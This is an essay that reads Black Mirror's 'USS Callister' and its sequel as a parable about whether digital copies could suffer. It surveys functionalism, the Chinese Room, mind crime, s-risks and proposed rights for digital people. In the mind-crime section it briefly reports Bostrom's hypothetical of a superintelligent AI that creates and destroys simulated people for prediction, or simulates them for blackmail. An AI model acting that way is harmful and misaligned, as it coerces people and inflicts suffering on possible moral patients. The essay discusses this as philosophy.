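# Black Mirror's "USS Callister" as a parable of digital mind suffering

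## The episode, its sequel and what a story can show

"USS Callister" is an episode of *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's British anthology series about technology. Brooker wrote it with William Bridges, Toby Haynes directed it, and Netflix released it on 29 December 2017 as the first episode of the fourth series. It runs 76 minutes and won four Primetime Emmy Awards, including outstanding television movie. Its main character is a programmer who makes conscious digital copies of his coworkers and torments them inside a private video game. People often use the episode as an example when they discuss whether software could suffer and what someone who runs a simulation may do to those inside it. A sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity", followed in April 2025.

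A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a person or built from scratch. A digital copy is a digital mind made to reproduce a particular living person, who is called the original. Most reviewers call the copies in the episode "clones". The operator is whoever controls the computer and the simulated world in which a digital mind exists. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, as a dog's do on most views. Brooker and Bridges present the copies as sentient throughout, and the drama works only on viewers who accept them as moral patients.

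### The first episode

Robert Daly is chief technology officer of Callister Inc., which makes Infinity, an online virtual-reality space game. He wrote the game, but his business partner, James Walton, takes the credit, and the staff ignore or mock Daly. At home he plays an offline build of Infinity that he has altered to look like *Space Fleet*, an old television show that closely resembles *Star Trek*. He plays the captain, and his crew are digital copies of people from the office.

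Hatchett (2025), in *Revisit Black Mirror Fan Favorite 'USS Callister' Ahead of Season 7's Sequel*, recounts how Nanette Cole joins them. Cole is a new programmer who admires Daly's work, and Daly overhears her telling a colleague that her admiration is strictly professional. He takes the lid of her coffee cup from the trash, swabs it for DNA and uploads the result. Her copy wakes on the ship, disoriented, and refuses to play along. Daly then removes the copy's facial features, leaving her unable to see or breathe. She cannot die, so she keeps suffocating until she gives in.

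Daly has treated the rest of the crew similarly. Karl, whom he has cast as the villain Valdack, begs to be killed, and Daly answers that killing is against the Space Fleet code. Daly turned Gillian from marketing into a monster called an Arachnajax because she would not cooperate, and he does the same to Shania Lowry when she speaks up for Nanette. To punish Walton's copy, Daly copied Walton's son Tommy, released the boy into space and made the father watch him die.

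Nanette plans to escape through a wormhole, which is how a coming update to Infinity appears inside Daly's version of the game. She expects it to delete the whole crew, which she prefers to remaining under his control. Walton's copy points out that deletion wouldn't stop Daly from making them all again, including Tommy, because he keeps everybody's DNA in his fridge. The crew therefore need help from outside, so they use private photographs from the original Nanette's online account to blackmail her into stealing the samples from Daly's apartment. Walton's copy burns to death restarting the ship's engines. The others fly through the wormhole and, to their surprise, survive, arriving in the public version of the game with their normal bodies back. Daly is still connected to his own version when the update deletes it. His body sits inert in his chair, and Brooker has said that he starves there,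 because he had hung a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door.

### The sequel

Once the copies are free, they can die. In *Black Mirror* (2025), a companion article on "Into Infinity", Hatchett describes a crew that survives by stealing credits from other players and has already lost Lowry. Brooker calls the copies "effectively humans in a video game", but the other players think it is only a game and don't know what they are shooting at.

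The living Walton does know about the copies once the original Nanette has worked out what Daly did, and he would rather erase them than help them. He enters the game and opens fire, killing Karl's copy, and later summons every player the crew has robbed to kill the rest. He fears prison because twelve years earlier he used the same illegal technology to copy Daly, and left the copy, called Bob, alone at the centre of the game to generate its planets without end. Bob is still working when Nanette's copy reaches him. He offers to move her into the body of her original, who is in a coma after a car accident, but she notices that he is duplicating her instead, so that one Nanette would stay behind to keep him company. They fight and she kills him, which sets off the deletion of the entire game. She gets out just in time and wakes in her original's body with the surviving crew inside her head.

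Bob's captivity differs from Nanette's in motive. Daly wants to humiliate his copies, whereas Walton has no apparent interest in how Bob feels. Walton wants planets, and he gets them by keeping Bob in solitary confinement for twelve years.

### What the makers and the critics took it to be about

The copies began as a solution to a plotting problem. In Den of Geek's *Black Mirror season 4*, an interview with Brooker and the producer Annabel Jones, Brooker recalls that he wanted to do a space episode and decided it would have to take place in a simulation. He then wondered about people who are "copied in" and trapped there as in a prison. The idea of making the captain the villain came after that. One model for him was Playtime Fontayne, a grown man in the British comic *Viz* who makes everybody play children's games.

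Another influence was "It's a Good Life", a 1961 episode of *The Twilight Zone* about a small boy with godlike powers whose whole town lives in terror of displeasing him. Brooker told *Entertainment Weekly*, in a statement reprinted by Contactmusic, that the boy's story "was the starting point", but he told Den of Geek that the influence was probably unconscious. Either way, "USS Callister" borrowed the tyrant, whose powers in *The Twilight Zone* have nothing to do with computers. The team joked that they were making an adult *Toy Story*. Brooker explained the joke to Joey Moser of Awards Daily by citing the moment when Andy, the child who owns the toys, leaves the room and they all start talking. Daly's crew do the same when he pauses the game to collect a pizza.

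When an interviewer from VICE said that many of the season's stories centre on sexual exploitation, Brooker answered that this one was "a story about power" and "a story about a tyrant", a man who is unwell and whose power nobody checks. This fits what he says about the series in general. In The Irish Times' *Charlie Brooker on hitting the reset button in the new Black Mirror* (2023), he complained about people who take the series for a warning about technology, when usually "it's a weak human who messes things up". In Michigan Public's *'Black Mirror' creator pulls from reality in dystopian season 7, out now* (2025), he called technology "a neutral tool" and declined to name a lesson for viewers.

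Many critics also thought the episode was about Daly's character, and specifically about his being a man. Reactor's *Black Mirror Uses Star Trek Tropes to Critique Male Nerd Fantasies* (2018), a review by Natalie Zutter, discusses how the women of the crew flatter Daly to protect themselves, and leaves the nature of the digital copies for a different essay. Gizmodo Australia describes the episode as being about fandom, entitlement and totalitarianism. Other reviewers compared Daly with the film producer Harvey Weinstein, as the first allegations against Weinstein had appeared a few months before the release. Jones accepted much of this, and named toxic masculinity in the workplace as a theme when she spoke to Moser. Brooker was more reluctant, and insisted to VICE that Daly resents the men as much as the women. A minority of critics treated machine consciousness as the main subject. PC Gamer's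 *Black Mirror gives us a VR roleplaying nightmare* compares the episode with "White Christmas", an earlier *Black Mirror* story in which a man tortures a digital copy until she agrees to work as a household assistant.

Even philosophers have classed the episode under topics other than digital suffering. The reading list for the collection *Black Mirror and Philosophy* gives "petty jealousy" and "revenge fantasies" as the human failings that the episode magnifies. The book's chapter on "USS Callister" is about how people should act in video games, and its further reading covers whether violent games make players aggressive. A separate chapter covers whether digital copies feel pain.

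These readings still depend on the copies' sentience more than is acknowledged. A commenter on Zutter's review who had not seen the episode objected that Daly seemed somewhat creepy but essentially harmless to his employees. If the copies feel nothing, that is a fair description of much of what he does. He would still be stealing DNA and indulging an ugly private hobby, but he would not be imprisoning anyone.

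### DNA and memory

The plot requires the copies to remember their originals' lives. Nanette's copy knows which photographs will frighten the real Nanette into burglary, and Walton's copy loves Walton's son. DNA cannot supply these memories. A genome influences how a brain develops, but it doesn't record what a person later sees, learns or does. Identical twins have nearly the same DNA but don't share memories. Andrew Sayre, another of Zutter's commenters, remarked that one might as well expect a DNA sample to reproduce the clothes a person was wearing and the change in their pockets.

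The writers knew that DNA could not account for the characters' memories. In their first draft, each character's memories came from a "Grain", an implant from an earlier episode that records everything its wearer sees and hears. This would have been only a partial explanation, since a recording of sights and sounds leaves out what the person thought and felt. Brooker cut the Grain because showing the recordings as well as the DNA was too much detail. In the finished episode, when Nanette asks how Daly's machine works, Lowry tells her only that it is a "gizmo".

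How much this matters depends on what someone wants the story for, but it means the episode fails as a forecast. Futurism's *Dark Future*, an article on when sentient avatars of this kind will arrive, says that getting a person's behaviour out of their genes is "inefficient, if not impossible". It proposes instead training software on a large record of the person's thoughts, speech and behaviour, which is a different technology with different risks. DNA does not even give a dependable likeness. In a *New York Times* test that the article mentions, none of 50 staff members could identify a colleague from a face generated from DNA. A viewer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the episode that a discarded coffee cup exposes its owner to digital captivity.

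The flaw also weakens any claim that Daly has captured his actual coworkers. A being grown from Nanette's genome alone would be something like a twin who had never met her. Kevin Warwick of Coventry University told Futurism that even a perfect copy would start to diverge from the original as soon as it was made.

But the question of what an operator may do to a sentient being in his power does not depend on how the being got there. One of Zutter's readers suggested replacing the DNA with a script that Daly hides in Infinity to copy people's minds when they log in to play. Everything on the ship could then happen as before. Most of the torments do not even need a copied person. Suffocating without end would be as bad for a sentient digital mind built from scratch. Walton's punishment is the exception, since it works only on someone who remembers having a child.

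### The story as a thought experiment

*Through a screen darkly* (2021), a chapter in the collection *Philosophical Reflections on Black Mirror*, argues for "televisual philosophy". It does so partly by reading the episodes as thought experiments, the kind of invented cases philosophers often argue from. It also reads them as a critique of modern technology and as commentary on television itself.

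In a thought experiment like this one, Brooker and Bridges can stipulate, without proof, that the copies feel pain as people do, much as a physics teacher stipulates a frictionless slope. The question is then whether Daly may treat them as he does. Viewers who accept the premise may learn something about their own moral views, for instance that the fact that Karl is made of code does nothing to excuse Daly's refusal to let him die. But their answer, however confident, is not evidence that anyone could make such a copy, or that the copy would feel anything. Philosophers disagree about both, and have to argue about them on other grounds.

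Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, named the mistake of running the inference backwards in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, after finding that people kept answering him with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. A summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted on the forum LessWrong describes the mistake as a sampling problem, because an author invents and selects events to suit a story, so they are not representative of anything else. "USS Callister" kept the DNA and dropped the Grain because the DNA was quicker to show. Haynes considered ending on Daly's motionless body, and the crew got their happier last scene because Brooker thought that not every episode had to end badly. Brooker also told Michigan Public that he avoids checking his ideas with experts because he fears hearing that he has got them all wrong. Choices like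 these are not evidence of how real operators would behave, or of whether real digital minds could escape from them.

Another weakness of the episode as a test of moral intuitions is that Daly does too many things wrong at once. He steals from living people, forces kisses on women who work for him and murders a child in front of the father. Someone who recoils from him may be reacting to his attitude to the real Nanette as much as to anything that happens to her copy. A philosopher designing the case would remove these features one at a time. Bob's story in the sequel partly does this by removing the sadism and the sexual menace, which leaves a digital mind working alone for somebody else's profit.

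Viewers also know more about the copies than any operator could. Cristin Milioti plays both Nanettes, and the camera stays with the copy when Daly is out of the room, so viewers don't seriously doubt that the copy is conscious. Daly can only observe the behaviour of characters in a game he modified himself. Zutter's commenters argued over whether Daly believes the crew are sentient. His treatment of Tommy suggests that he does, because the punishment makes sense only if he expects Walton's copy to grieve. But a program that only acted as if it were grieving would have obeyed him just as well.

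## Whether the copies could suffer, and whether that settles the wrong

The usual argument that a real copy of Nanette would suffer relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system processes information and not on what the system is made of. If functionalism is true, a computer that processes information exactly as Nanette's brain does has a mind like hers, one that can feel fear and pain. If it is false, the copy might scream and plead without feeling anything.

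### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a digital copy who puts a virtual hand on a virtual stove. The copy receives the signals that a burning hand would send, processes them as the original person would, cries "Ow!" and pulls the hand away. Karnofsky believes the copy would be in pain if the simulation were detailed and accurate enough, and he defends this view with two thought experiments.

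Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in Karnofsky's brain with an electronic device that detects the signals arriving from other neurons and sends out exactly what the old neuron would have sent. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so he behaves as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until only devices are left, and Karnofsky's behaviour still hasn't changed. Karnofsky argues that even if his experience had dimmed along the way, he could not have noticed. Noticing could have changed his behaviour, for instance by making him remark on it, and the set-up rules out any such change. Finally, someone takes the network of devices out of his head and feeds it signals directly instead of through his eyes and ears. The result is a simulation of his brain running on a computer, and he did not notice his feelings fade at any stage.

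Failing to notice a loss doesn't show that there was none. People who slowly go deaf can fail to notice for years, although their behaviour usually reveals the loss. If experience faded completely during the replacements, the person would sincerely report a burning hand but feel nothing. This would be strange, but the set-up alone does not rule it out.

In Karnofsky's other case, he talks with his own digital copy. The copy says he is conscious when asked, and still says so after being shown that he is running on a computer. Karnofsky would also still say he was conscious if somebody showed him that he was running on one. The copy reasons exactly as Karnofsky does and has access to the same facts, so Karnofsky sees no rational basis for trusting his own conclusion and dismissing the copy's.

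The copy's insistence proves little by itself, because an accurate copy would insist whether or not it felt anything. The argument depends on what causes the insistence. A pattern of activity in his brain makes Karnofsky say that he is conscious, and the copy has the same pattern. Someone who thinks that only living neurons can feel must therefore accept that a perfect copy would say the same things about its feelings even if it had none.

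Karnofsky expects his view to be fairly common among philosophers of mind. He relies on a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers endorsed physicalism, roughly the view that everything, including minds, is physical, and 27.1% endorsed the opposite. This support is indirect, since a physicalist can still hold that only biological matter produces consciousness, though Karnofsky believes few do. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley, however, describe functionalism as deeply controversial among the relevant experts, and have tried to find out what digital minds feel without assuming that functionalism is true.

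### Dancing qualia, and a strategy for preventing suffering

Saad and Bradley use an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. In this thought experiment, a woman looks at a red apple while scientists swap her neurons for silicon chips that do the same job, up to a tenth of the brain at a time. Ten swaps are enough to replace the whole brain, so if the all-silicon brain would see the apple as green, at least one swap must shift the colour noticeably.

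The scientists can stop at that swap and switch back and forth between the neurons and the chips. The woman's experience should now alternate between redder and greener. But the neurons and the chips do the same job, so nothing she says or does will change. If the scientists ask whether anything strange is happening, she will say she is still just looking at a red apple. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person whose mind is working normally could miss such a large change in her own experience. They therefore reject the supposition that led to this result, and conclude that the silicon brain's experience is much like the original's.

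Their conclusion is only that if a digital system of this kind is conscious, its experiences are similar to the human's. That gives a reason to think that a conscious copy of Nanette would find suffocation agonising rather than, say, pleasant, but showing that she is conscious still requires something like Karnofsky's case. The conclusion also leaves room for small differences, because a person might well overlook a small flicker in their experience.

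The dancing-qualia argument also does not prove functionalism. It covers only systems that could be reached from a human brain by gradual replacements that preserve how the brain works. Saad and Bradley give the example of an antimatter duplicate of a person. According to functionalism, the duplicate has the same experiences as the person, but nobody could turn one into the other piece by piece, because matter and antimatter annihilate each other. The argument therefore does not show how the duplicate feels.

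They base a practical strategy on this, called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Developers would create an advanced digital system only if such a series of replacements could in principle connect it to a normally functioning human, though nobody would have to carry them out. This gives developers access to the system's experiences, which they can infer from its functional states. They would monitor those states and prevent the system from entering any that mark suffering in humans, including cries, complaints and whatever signs neuroscience finds in the brain. They could not just delete the system's pain centre, because the system would no longer match a normal human and its experiences would be unknown again.

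The strategy suits whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a detailed simulation of it. It would rule out nearly all advanced systems built with machine learning, because they would be unlikely to share the brain's organisation. Saad and Bradley object to these systems because nobody could tell whether they suffer.

If one ignores the DNA problem and assumes that Daly's copies are accurate, Access, Monitor, Prevent would permit their creation. But Daly uses his access to find out what hurts each crew member, and then does it. The strategy is meant for developers who want to avoid causing suffering, and it offers no protection against an operator who enjoys causing it.

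### Objections from understanding, unity and the body

The best-known objection to functionalism about computers is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up which symbols to send back. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man does not understand the conversation. Searle concludes that a computer does not understand anything merely by running the right program. The same reasoning seems to apply to pain, because a computer could follow rules for producing Nanette's screams without anyone feeling pain.

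Gamez and Johnson (2020) ask in *Consciousness technology in Black Mirror. Do cookies feel pain?* whether the digital copies in the series, called "cookies" in "White Christmas", would be conscious, and how anyone could tell. Their chapter appears in *Black Mirror and Philosophy*, whose reading list pairs Searle's paper with a reply by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, instructions included, may understand Chinese although he doesn't. SelfAwarePatterns' *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019) imagines asking the room unplanned questions about the village where it "grew up", the schools and restaurants there, and the sports teams it followed. If the room can answer them all, at some point it becomes reasonable to think that the system contains somebody who believes they grew up in China.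 Searle's answer to the usual reply was that the man could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Copeland objects that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow logically, because something the man's brain is doing may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

Karnofsky's copy simulates neurons rather than looking up replies in a book, but Searle had considered that case too. He imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes and valves arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. Functionalists don't find this obvious, because no single neuron understands Chinese either, and it would be just as hard to believe that a mass of neurons could if there were no Chinese speakers to prove it.

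Tech Policy Press' *Suffering Is Real. AI Consciousness Is Not* draws a different lesson from the Chinese Room, which is that a computation is an abstract tool people use in their thinking and cannot itself think. This claim is more plausible for a program on paper than for a brain full of electronic neurons, which would move a person's arms and legs whether or not anyone interpreted the neurons as computing. The claim therefore applies mainly to Karnofsky's last step, in which the brain becomes a simulation on a computer.

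Andrés Gómez Emilsson, a consciousness researcher at the Qualia Research Institute, objects to the replacements themselves. In *Costs of Embodiment*, he starts from the fact that a moment of experience contains many things at once. Someone who sees a blue patch beside a yellow one experiences both together, and the yellow affects how the blue appears. Philosophers call the question of how these parts combine the binding problem. Gómez Emilsson argues that a conventional digital computer cannot combine them into one experience. Engineers design computers so that the state of the whole machine does not influence the individual operations, and he sees nothing in the movement of electrons between transistors that could mark where one experience ends and another begins. If he is right, Nanette's copy is many separate operations, with no single subject that could experience suffocation.

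He also charges Chalmers with begging the question, because the replacement argument assumes that a brain can be divided into components, each of which a device can replace. If experience depends on a physical process that involves the brain as a whole, the devices might pass on all the right signals and still destroy that process. His own candidate for the process is a structure in the brain's electromagnetic field.

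Saad and Bradley's version partly answers this, because the replacements have to preserve whatever level of organisation determines behaviour, which may be lower than the neuron. If an electromagnetic field affects when neurons fire, the devices must reproduce that effect, but a computer could perhaps calculate it without having the field. Gómez Emilsson would then have to say that the copy describes a unified view of the blue and yellow patches in perfect detail but has no such view. He could accept that, but it is as strange as a copy that reports a burning hand and feels nothing. His theory of the field is also much more speculative than the observation that experiences have many parts, so the binding problem is a reason to doubt digital minds but falls well short of showing that they are impossible.

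Another objection is that consciousness requires a living body. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, whose paper is also on the *Black Mirror and Philosophy* reading list, argue that processes in the skull are not enough for consciousness and that a mere computer simulation could not be conscious in the robust way people are. Karnofsky's patient keeps his body until the last step, so Thompson and Cosmelli could accept the earlier replacements and reject only that step.

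The obvious reply is to simulate the body as well. Nanette's copy has arms, legs and a face, which Daly removes to suffocate her. Someone who thinks experience requires a living body can still point out that nothing in her depends on air. Suffocation matters to an animal because it kills the animal, whereas Daly can keep her gasping for as long as he likes. But people who have lost a limb often feel pain where it used to be, which suggests that pain depends more on what the brain registers than on the condition of the body part. This doesn't refute Thompson and Cosmelli, since an amputee still has the rest of a living body.

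Neither these objections nor the arguments they challenge are decisive. In *AI and Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, reviews the best-known general arguments for and against consciousness in near-term AI and judges that none of them "takes us far". An accurate copy of a person is an easier case than most AI systems because it would at least have a human's functional organisation, but it would still be reasonable to be unsure whether the copy was conscious.

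### Grains of sand and expected hours

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and other neglected beings, thinks that sentience comes in degrees and that even ordinary game characters may have a trace of it. On the website Reducing Suffering, he points out that many characters have hit points, which measure how badly off they are, and that some act to protect them. In the strategy game *Revenge of the Titans*, drones take damage into account when they choose a target. The Goombas in *Super Mario* are much simpler and walk in one direction until they hit an obstacle. Tomasik compares human sentience to a boulder and that of present-day game characters to perhaps a grain of sand.

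Many of his readers object that these characters don't monitor their own states as real feeling requires. Tomasik grants that this may matter, but he doubts that self-monitoring is all there is to emotion, and compares that idea to saying that only the manager of a team counts. He also admits that his criteria apply widely. Anyone who cares slightly about Goombas because they look goal-directed may have to care slightly about search engines and corporations too, and some people will take this as a reason to reject the criteria. The graded view changes little for Daly's crew, since an accurate copy of a person would be near the top of the scale.

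Someone who is unsure whether a being can suffer may try to weigh the suffering by its probability. The following figures are invented. Suppose an operator torments seven copies for two hours a day for a year, and there is a 10% chance that they are sentient:

7 × 2 × 365 = 5,110 hours of torment

5,110 × 0.10 = 511 expected hours

By this calculation, the year of play is as bad as something certain to cause 511 hours of similar torment, or about three weeks without a break. But 511 is an average, not a likely outcome. If the copies are all alike, there will be either 5,110 hours of suffering or none. Someone with Tomasik's view could also reach 511 by assuming that the copies are certainly sentient but feel everything at a tenth of human intensity. That situation is very different, even though it comes out equally bad in this calculation.

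The calculation counts every hour equally and assumes that an hour on the clock is an hour for the copy. Saad and Bradley cite estimates that emulated brains could run up to a million times faster than biological ones. At just ten times human speed, the same year of play would contain 5,110 expected hours. The calculation also omits the time the crew spend waiting while Daly is at work. Its weakest input is the 10%, which no measurement supports. Using 1% instead would give about 51 expected hours at human speed.

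Some philosophers reject such sums. John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering does not add up across people, because nobody experiences the total. Others object that the method lets large numbers of very unlikely minds outweigh a few probable ones. If players spend 5.11 billion hours shooting simple game characters, and the characters have a one-in-a-million chance of suffering as people do, the expected total is 5,110 hours. That is ten times the figure for the tormented copies, but few people would conclude that ordinary players are doing something ten times worse.

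We can judge Daly's game without answering any of this. On the invented figures, he takes a one-in-ten risk of torturing seven people in exchange for an evening's entertainment. Someone who refuses to add up the hours can still think this is an unacceptable risk to take for fun.

### If the copies feel nothing

Daly may be doing wrong even if the copies are not sentient. In their chapter of *Black Mirror and Philosophy*, Russ Hamer and Steven Gubka consider both his theft of DNA and his treatment of the copies. They apply several ethical approaches and conclude that his actions towards the copies are very likely immoral, but that we cannot be certain without knowing his thoughts.

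Abusing a likeness that feels nothing may still be objectionable because it may affect how the abuser treats people. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Futurism that the digital sphere "makes it easier to cross the line" and that this can lead to disrespect for humans. She compared it to abusing an android that isn't conscious, which she thinks sets a harmful precedent. Her point does not depend on the copies being sentient, and she has doubted that they would be. She told Nautilus that people who uploaded their minds to a computer "wouldn't be conscious", although in Edge's *The Future of the Mind* she describes her attitude to machine consciousness in general as "wait-and-see".

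David Gunkel, a professor at Northern Illinois University, was less sure about the effect on people. He told Futurism that abusing a virtual or robotic version of something might encourage violence or might deflect it away from people, and that nobody has ever been able to settle which. Research on violent video games is also inconclusive. Tomasik writes on Reducing Suffering that some studies find no causal link with real violence, while others, including experiments, suggest one. Daly's case differs from an ordinary violent game because his victims look like the colleagues he sees at work. Schneider's worry is plausible for someone in that position, but it is a prediction about behaviour and could be wrong.

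Hamer and Gubka leave open what Daly is thinking, but the plot offers some evidence. He murders Tommy to punish Walton's copy, which suggests, but does not prove, that he thinks the copy can suffer. He can also alter his own version of Infinity as he likes, so if he regarded the crew as ordinary game characters, he could presumably program them to obey. Instead he threatens them, hurts them and waits for them to give in. He may want realistic resistance, as players often do, and not care whether there is any feeling behind it, but that fits badly with his grudge against the real Walton, which he satisfies by making the copy watch the child die.

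We may not know what Daly believes about the copies, but few of the possibilities excuse him. If he thinks they suffer, he is trying to torture people, and he is to blame for that even if he is wrong. If he isn't sure, he is risking their suffering for his own amusement. Only a sincere and well-founded belief that they feel nothing would help him much, and the copies give him good reason to doubt it, since they remember their lives and beg him to stop. Even that belief would lessen only his blame, not the harm. If Walton's copy is sentient, losing his son is just as painful whatever Daly believes.

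## Mind crime and the power of whoever runs the simulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on advanced AI. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses it for computations that are morally wrong regardless of their effects on the outside world, for example because they contain sentient minds that somebody mistreats. Unlike the victims of most computer crime, these minds exist inside the computer.

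The offender in Bostrom's book is a superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations. The AI aims to make accurate predictions, not to hurt anyone, but a detailed enough model of a frightened person might itself be frightened. An AI might also simulate people for blackmail, by threatening to harm them.

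Bostrom lists mind crime among the "malignant" failures of AI, which involve human extinction and leave no second chance. A member of the reading group objected that mind crime doesn't belong there, because an AI could commit it repeatedly without stopping real humans from doing anything. Daly's colleagues at Callister Inc. likewise go on with their jobs while their copies suffer.

According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics: what duties do we owe a sentient digital mind*, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general. Daly is guilty under both Rourke's definition and the 2018 one, since neither requires the offender to be an AI.

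### Cruelty, profit and indifference

Bostrom's AI has more in common with Walton than with Daly, since Walton keeps Bob captive only for the planets he makes.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. Seven victims on one man's computer fall far short of that, but digital minds could become extremely numerous. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever been born, while Bostrom and his co-authors cite an estimate that the resources within humanity's reach in space could eventually support 10<sup>58</sup> or more human minds running on computers.

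Most of the reasons Bostrom and colleagues give for worrying that these minds will be mistreated involve no cruelty, though they don't rank the possible motives. Developers may create sentient agents by accident, since training an AI system can involve running many versions of it against one another. Policymakers are not used to considering the welfare of software, and laws to protect it may strike people as silly, as the first laws against animal cruelty did. Competition could also weaken any protections that exist, because a country that forbids the exploitation of digital workers may lose business to one that allows it.

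Tobias Baumann, who writes about s-risks, calls suffering that arises as a side effect "incidental" and suffering that somebody inflicts on purpose "agential". Factory farming is a common example of incidental suffering. Farmers confine billions of chickens because it is cheap, not because they hate them.

Cruelty could still do more damage per victim. An indifferent operator has no reason to keep hurting someone once the harm stops being useful. If Walton could get the same planets from a contented Bob at no extra cost, he would presumably do so. Daly would refuse a contented crew that served him equally well, because he wants his crew to suffer. A cruel operator who controlled billions of minds would therefore be extremely dangerous, even if such people are rare.

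Cases like Daly's might not stay rare. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which companies sell cheap access to simulated worlds, and some customers use them to practise murder, terrorism and torture. Online leaderboards rank the most shocking acts. The customers' motives are much the same as Daly's, except that they compete for an audience while he keeps his hobby secret. The scenario is invented and is not evidence that many customers would behave this way.

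Bad operators may also be over-represented among those who run simulations. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) lists research, entertainment and bringing back the dead among the reasons an advanced civilisation might simulate human beings. It argues that benevolent simulators would mostly refuse to create people who suffer, which leaves indifferent or malicious ones to do it. The paper is about whether humanity lives in a simulation, but the reasoning also applies to Daly's machine. A decent programmer who could copy her coworkers from their coffee cups would choose not to, so most of the copies would belong to people like Daly and Walton. The paper does allow that a benevolent simulator might create people but switch off their experiences whenever the pain became intense.

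### Simulants

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) uses the term "simulants" for minds that exist mainly to live in simulated worlds, for purposes of entertainment, art or research. He mentions that people wishing to "play god" might make some of them, and he counts the characters in *The Sims* and *Dwarf Fortress* among their forerunners. Gizmodo Australia similarly describes Daly as "basically running his own Sims game".

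Shiller distinguishes simulants from "pretense partners", which take on roles for a human's benefit, as the characters in an ordinary video game do. Daly's crew have their own aims and relationships, as simulants do, but he forces them to act as pretense partners in a story about himself.

To compare such systems without settling whether they feel anything, Shiller scores each kind from 1 to 3 on five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, learning, and general intelligence. He then squares the total and divides by 225, the highest possible result. Simulants get 14 points and virtual researchers get 9:

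14² ÷ 225 = 0.87

9² ÷ 225 = 0.36

He considers simulants highly speculative because they meet no obvious need and might be controversial. In his median projection, social systems such as virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters are the most numerous. But a few unlikely scenarios with enormous populations raise the average, and inhabitants of simulations and replacements for white-collar workers contribute most to it.

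These scores complicate the view that profit is the main danger. A system with little personality can often do a company's work, and Shiller notes that companies have good reasons to avoid selling anything that looks like a slave. But somebody who builds a simulated world for entertainment wants lifelike inhabitants. The owner of a popular simulation might let them suffer simply because audiences like drama, so indifference still seems a likelier cause of large-scale suffering than sadism like Daly's.

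### What Daly can do to his crew

In the final section of Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky writes that whoever controls a digital person's environment "could have almost unlimited control over them". Daly controls his digital crew's bodies and senses. He takes away Nanette's face to suffocate her, and he gives none of the crew genitals because sex is "not the Space Fleet way". TV Obsessive points out that he also takes away Gillian's speech when he turns her into a monster. Bostrom and his co-authors worry that some digital minds will have no voice or facial expressions with which to arouse human sympathy, and Daly can take both away from people who had them.

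Daly can also refuse to let anyone die, as Karl finds when he begs for death. An ordinary torturer has to be careful not to kill the victim, who will die eventually in any case.

Deletion would not put the crew beyond Daly's reach either, because he could make new copies from the DNA in his fridge. It is debatable whether a new Walton would be the same person as the old one, but Daly would still have somebody to torment. The crew also can't bargain by threatening to destroy themselves, since he would lose little if they did.

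Because Daly has Tommy's DNA, he can still control Walton's copy after killing the boy, by threatening to bring him back and kill him again. An ordinary kidnapper who kills a child has nothing left to threaten the parents with.

Finally, Daly isolates the crew by keeping them in an offline version of the game. Nobody who might help them knows they exist, including their originals. Without this isolation, everything else he does would be much riskier, because a single outsider who found out could report him.

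### Rights for digital people

Karnofsky's FAQ on Cold Takes describes a deliberately optimistic future in which a private company owns the server but the digital people on it have full legal rights. The following table compares Daly's behaviour with the main protections in that future.

| Karnofsky's protection | What it would have barred |
|---|---|
| At first, only adults may be copied | Making Tommy |
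| Digital people know their situation and how to contact key people outside | Hiding the crew in an offline game |
| Their initial environment contains no violence or inflicted suffering | Suffocating Nanette and throwing Tommy into space |
| The server's owner makes no significant changes to it without their consent | Turning Gillian and Lowry into monsters |
| The owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing | Refusing to let Karl die |

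The fourth row assumes that a person's body counts as part of the environment. Even if it doesn't, Daly would be breaking the rules, because Karnofsky also has digital people design their own bodies. He comes closest to meeting the duty to inform, since the crew know what they are. He would also fail before any of these protections applied, because people in Karnofsky's scenario choose to have their brains scanned, and Daly copies his colleagues without asking.

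Stored DNA creates a problem for the right to stop existing, because Daly could let one Karl die and make another the next day. Karnofsky's rules would at least make this expensive, since each new digital person must start with a prepaid contract that guarantees the option of running until at least 100 years after the original's birth. The second Karl would have the same rights as the first. But after the contract runs out, the owner may stop running someone who would rather go on living.

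Walton could have obtained his planets legally under this system. Karnofsky's digital people have bank accounts and can take jobs, so Walton could have hired a willing copy on a salary, and the copy would have been free to resign.

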